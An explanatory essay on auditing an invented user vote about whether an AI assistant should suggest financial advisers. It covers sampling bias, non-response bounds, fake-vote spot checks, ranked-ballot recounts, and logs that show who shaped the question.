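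The OECD's *Evaluation Guidelines for Representative Deliberative Processes* set out criteria for judging citizens' assemblies, most of which also suit a vote in an app. Organisers should ask a clear and neutral question, say in advance how they will use the answer, and publish the source of the money. They should also state the counting formula, let others audit the results, and respond publicly to those results.

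Evaluators should have no stake in the outcome and no part in running the process. In a 2020 review, the OECD found that only 7% of processes had an independent evaluation, while 67% relied on feedback from the participants themselves. It recommends hiring evaluators at the design stage, which in this case would let them insist that the operator keep records it might otherwise delete, such as when each account voted. But the OECD had small groups in mind, so its criteria offer little help with a turnout of 0.4% or with fake accounts, which evaluators need some arithmetic to assess.

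### Who took part

The vote came out 18 points above the panel. By Meng's formula, that gap implies a correlation between voting and favouring the rule of

0.18 / (√(0.996/0.004) × √(0.44 × 0.56)) ≈ 0.023.

The effective sample size is then about 8, meaning that the 400,000 votes measure what users want about as accurately as asking eight users at random would. The panel's figure could be off by 3 points, so the true gap may be anywhere from 15 to 21 points, which gives an effective sample size between 5 and 11.

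A correlation of 0.023 here means supporters were about twice as likely to vote as opponents. If 44% of users favour the rule, 248,000 of 44 million supporters voted (0.56%), compared with 152,000 of 56 million opponents (0.27%). This difference could easily arise if financial advisers told their clients about the vote.

The calculation cannot show that this is what happened, because a correlation worked out from the total error includes every source of error. Bradley and colleagues and their critics Reinhart and Tibshirani agree on this. Fake votes or a difference in wording would also raise the correlation, so the panel must see exactly the same question and background text as the voters.

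Anyone can repeat this arithmetic from the published totals, but only the operator has the list of users needed to draw the panel. It should sample accounts rather than conversations, because sampling conversations would over-represent heavy users.

The panel has a weakness too, because its margin of 3 points covers only chance and not the effect of people ignoring the invitation. Suppose the operator invited 5,000 users to get 1,000 answers, of which 440 were yes. Support among everyone invited would be 9% if all 4,000 silent users opposed the rule, and 89% if they all favoured it.

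Real polls have the same problem. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) cites a calculation by Dominitz and Manski in which a poll's reported error of about 3 points grows to about 49 once they allow for not knowing what non-respondents think. Chooi also examined a 2024 survey of 60,000 Americans, whose organisers had picked each respondent from an online panel to resemble a randomly drawn adult. Before weighting, the survey still had too few Trump voters. The correlation was −0.0030, close to Meng's figure for 2016. Smaller surveys can miss too. Two of three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the official vaccination figure.

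The extremes of 9% and 89% assume that the silent users all agree, which is implausible, so it is more useful to ask how different they would have to be from those who answered to change the conclusion. For a majority of all invited users to favour the rule, 51.5% of the silent ones would have to favour it. That is only 7.5 points more than among those who answered, and quite possible. For the vote's 62% to be right, 66.5% of the silent users would have to favour the rule, which is harder to believe. So the panel is good evidence against the 62% but weaker evidence that most users oppose the rule. If 80% of the invited users had answered in the same proportions, 74% of the rest would have to favour the rule to produce a majority, and the panel would be much more convincing.

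### Looking for false votes

Before opening a vote, an operator should work out how many false votes could decide it. Suppose 400,000 honest voters split as the panel did, with 44% for the rule and 56% against. That gives 176,000 votes for and 224,000 against, so just over 48,000 false yes votes would reverse the result. That number is equal to 0.05% of the assistant's users. Someone who could alter existing votes, for instance by tampering with the database, would need to switch only half as many.

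In election research, the margin of victory is the smallest number of votes that must change to alter the outcome (*Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling*, 2015). *Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins* (2015) also counts how many ballots someone would have to add, which is more useful when the concern is fake accounts. Blom, Stuckey and Teague write in *Towards Computing the Margin of Victory in STV Elections* (2017) that knowing the margin helps officials decide how much to spend on an audit and whether the mistakes it finds put the result in doubt.

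In the actual vote, yes led by 248,000 to 152,000. At least 96,000 of the yes votes, or 24% of all votes, would have to be false for the honest votes to be tied. About 129,000 yes votes, or 32% of all votes, would have to be false to explain the whole gap between the vote and the panel.

The operator can start with its logs, comparing yes votes by account age, hour of the vote and device. Suppose 60,000 votes came from accounts opened after the operator announced the vote, and 93% of these were for the rule, compared with 57% of the other 340,000. The new accounts look suspicious, but they may belong to real people whom a campaign persuaded to install the app. Without them, yes still has a majority among those who voted, and 13 of the 18 points remain unexplained. The operator could have avoided this uncertainty by announcing that only accounts opened before a certain date could vote.

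Outsiders cannot run this test because it requires private account data. They also cannot take the next step, which is to contact a random sample of voters.

To estimate a forgery rate of about 5% to within 2 points, the operator needs

1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 460 replies.

The Southern California air agency got five replies when it checked the emails opposing its rules. Even if all five people had confirmed their emails, up to about half of all the emails could still have been false.

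A smaller check can show that false votes did not decide the yes-or-no result, because it only has to rule out a rate of 24%. Suppose the operator picks 100 votes at random, reaches 90 of the voters and finds five false votes. If it also counts the ten it could not reach as false, the rate in the sample is 15%. Allowing for chance, the rate among all votes is at most just under 24%. A larger check with a poor response would be less useful. If the operator picked 767 votes, got 460 replies and found 23 false votes, the rate would be 5% among those who replied but could be anywhere from 3% to 43% in the whole sample.

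The operator also has to ask the right question. By messaging voters to ask "Did you cast this vote?", the operator will find people whose accounts someone else used, but not a person who runs a thousand accounts and can answer yes from each one. A short video call with each sampled voter would catch most of these cases. Some honest people will refuse the call, and the operator should pay those who take part for their time.

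People also forget what they have submitted. In 2019 GAO began emailing more than 10,000 people whose details were on comments about proposed US regulations. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2021) reports that, depending on the agency, an estimated 5% to 30% said they had not made the comment and 48% to 87% confirmed that they had. The margin of error for the first range was 9 points or less. At the agency with the fewest confirmations, at least 22% must have neither confirmed nor denied making the comment, presumably because many could not remember one from years earlier. The check also left out everyone who had given no email address, which was most commenters at eight of the ten agencies. An app's operator can reduce both problems because it can reach every account and ask within days.

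### Recounting the ballots

With only two options, nobody gains by voting against their real preference. Suppose the ballot also asked everyone to rank three versions of the rule, in case the operator adopted the rule. The versions would have the assistant suggest an adviser in every answer about investing ("always"), only when a large sum is at stake ("large sums"), or once per user ("once"). The 400,000 voters ranked them as follows.

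| First choice | Second | Last | Share of ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Once | Large sums | 36% |
| Always | Large sums | Once | 6% |
| Large sums | Once | Always | 23% |
| Large sums | Always | Once | 15% |
| Once | Large sums | Always | 16% |
| Once | Always | Large sums | 4% |

If the operator counts only first choices, "always" wins with 42%, ahead of "large sums" with 38%. It also wins a Borda count, with an average of 1.03 points per ballot to 0.99 for "once" and 0.98 for "large sums". But in a runoff, which eliminates "once" and passes its ballots to the voters' second choices, "large sums" beats "always" by 54% to 46%.

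Honest voters can produce this kind of disagreement, so it does not prove that anyone voted tactically. But the operator cannot call "always" the users' favourite without defending the counting rule, which it should have chosen before seeing the ballots.

The rankings are a better clue. Of the voters who put "always" first, 86% put "large sums", its main rival, last. Suppose the panel ranked the versions too, and only 40% of those who liked "always" best put "large sums" last. If the same share of voters who put "always" first had done so, "large sums" would have won the Borda count by 1.17 points to 1.03. Supporters of "always" may have ranked "large sums" last to help their favorite win, or they may have sincerely disliked it more than the panel did. The ballots look the same either way. Tactical voting would be the more likely explanation if the pattern began the day a trade association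 posted instructions for filling in the ballot.

Forged votes could also change this result much more easily than the yes-or-no one. On first choices, "always" leads by only 16,000 votes, or 4% of the total. A forgery rate of 5% would not have changed the yes-or-no result, but it could have decided which version won. An estimate of 5%, give or take 2 points, doesn't show whether there were enough forged votes to do that, because the range includes rates both above and below 4%. To reduce the uncertainty to 1 point, the operator would need more than 1,800 replies. It would be easier to admit that the first-choice count is too close to rely on.

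Outsiders can do the recounts if the operator publishes how many people gave each ranking. With three options there are six possible rankings, so six numbers are enough, and they identify nobody. With ten options, publication needs more care, because many rankings will be unique and someone who knows part of a person's ballot may be able to find the rest.

### Who shaped the question

None of these tests would reveal that an interested group had written the question. To detect this, the operator needs a log of every proposal, including the ones it never put to a vote. In the invented case, the log might look like this.

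| Proposal | Proposed by | Drafted by | Who gains | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a licensed adviser | Advisers' trade association | The operator's partnerships team | Advisers, and the operator, which sells them advertising | Went to a vote |
| Suggest free public advice services as well | Debt charity | Nobody | Users with little to invest | Rejected as "too complex" |
| Explain how advisers charge | 2,100 users | Nobody | Users who hire an adviser | Rejected without a reason |
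| Warn users about common investment scams | The operator's safety team | The same team | Users | Adopted without a vote |

Voters could choose only between paid advisers and nothing, because the operator had already rejected the free alternative. Some of the 62% may have wanted users to get help of any kind. The log also shows that the team that drafted the rule had a reason to want it passed.

This would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture, because it is a single decision and professional advice may well be good for users. But it does justify asking why suggesting a free service is more complex than suggesting a paid one.

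Giving reasons for every rejection is practical when the list is short. The OECD cites a youth forum in Barcelona, whose 99 randomly selected members made 22 recommendations in December 2021. By March 2022 the city had sent the members a response to each one. It accepted 18, said it was already doing two and explained why it rejected the other two.

Only the operator can keep a complete log, but outsiders can test it. The charity knows what it proposed and when, so it can check whether its proposal is in the log and whether the reason recorded there matches what the operator told it. Journalists can often use company accounts and lobbying records to find out who stands to gain.

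### What the operator may claim and do

The operator can report that 62% of the 400,000 accounts that voted supported the rule, as long as it also reports, in the same place, that 44% of a random panel supported it and that one in five of those invited to the panel answered. It should not say that users chose the rule, and it can't yet say that they rejected it, because the invitees who didn't answer could include enough supporters to make a majority.

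If the operator had promised to be bound by the vote, it should probably keep that promise, because the spot check found too few false votes to change the yes-or-no result. An operator that honours votes only when it likes the result will soon have trouble getting people to take part. It should also publish the panel's answer and set better terms for the next vote. If the vote was advisory, the operator should not adopt the rule on this evidence.

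The operator should next pick 400 of the 4,000 silent invitees at random and keep trying to reach them. Suppose it reaches 320, and 40% of them favour the rule. The estimate for all users would then be about 41%. Even allowing for chance, the rule would have majority support only if roughly three quarters of those it never reached were in favour. The operator could then say with some confidence that most users do not want the rule. If 55% of the 320 were in favour, the estimate would be 53%, and the vote would have been right about which side had the majority.

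The operator should also ask a new panel a better question, with free advice services among the options. The old votes may still help with smaller groups. A country with 2% of users has only about 20 people on the panel but may have 8,000 voters. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to combine the two kinds of data. "Doubly robust" methods both reweight the votes and predict the missing answers, and only one of the two models needs to be right. They can still fail if financial advisers voted in large numbers and the operator has no record of who they are.

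How certain the operator needs to be depends partly on how easily it can undo the change. The OECD's *Exploring New Frontiers in Citizen Participation in the Policy Cycle* includes reversibility among the things to consider when designing public participation. The operator could withdraw a suggestion about advisers within a day, so a short trial with a random group of users would be reasonable. It would need much firmer evidence before, say, permanently sharing users' financial questions with advisers.

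A sceptical outsider should ask for the following.

| What to ask for | What it can reveal | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| A dated plan from before the vote | Whether the operator chose the counting rule after seeing the ballots | Anyone |
| The exact wording, and the numbers of people invited to the panel and answering | Whether the panel is a fair comparison | Anyone, though only the operator can draw the panel |
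| Votes by account age, date and device | Clusters of false accounts | The operator, or an evaluator with access to its data |
| Spot-check results, including people who did not reply | Whether false votes could have decided the result | Only the operator can contact voters, but an evaluator can watch |
| The number of ballots with each ranking | Whether the winner depends on the counting rule | Anyone |
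| The log of proposals, with reasons for rejections | Whether voters had a real choice | People who made proposals, for their own entries |

Publishing account data would expose users and help the next attacker, so the operator has good reason to withhold it. The operator can still let an evaluator inspect the data in confidence. The outsider should ask who picked the evaluator and who paid. According to the OECD, the prime minister's department funded the evaluation of Ireland's citizens' assembly, but the Irish Research Council ran the process for awarding it. An AI company could likewise pay for an audit and let a university or research council choose the auditor.
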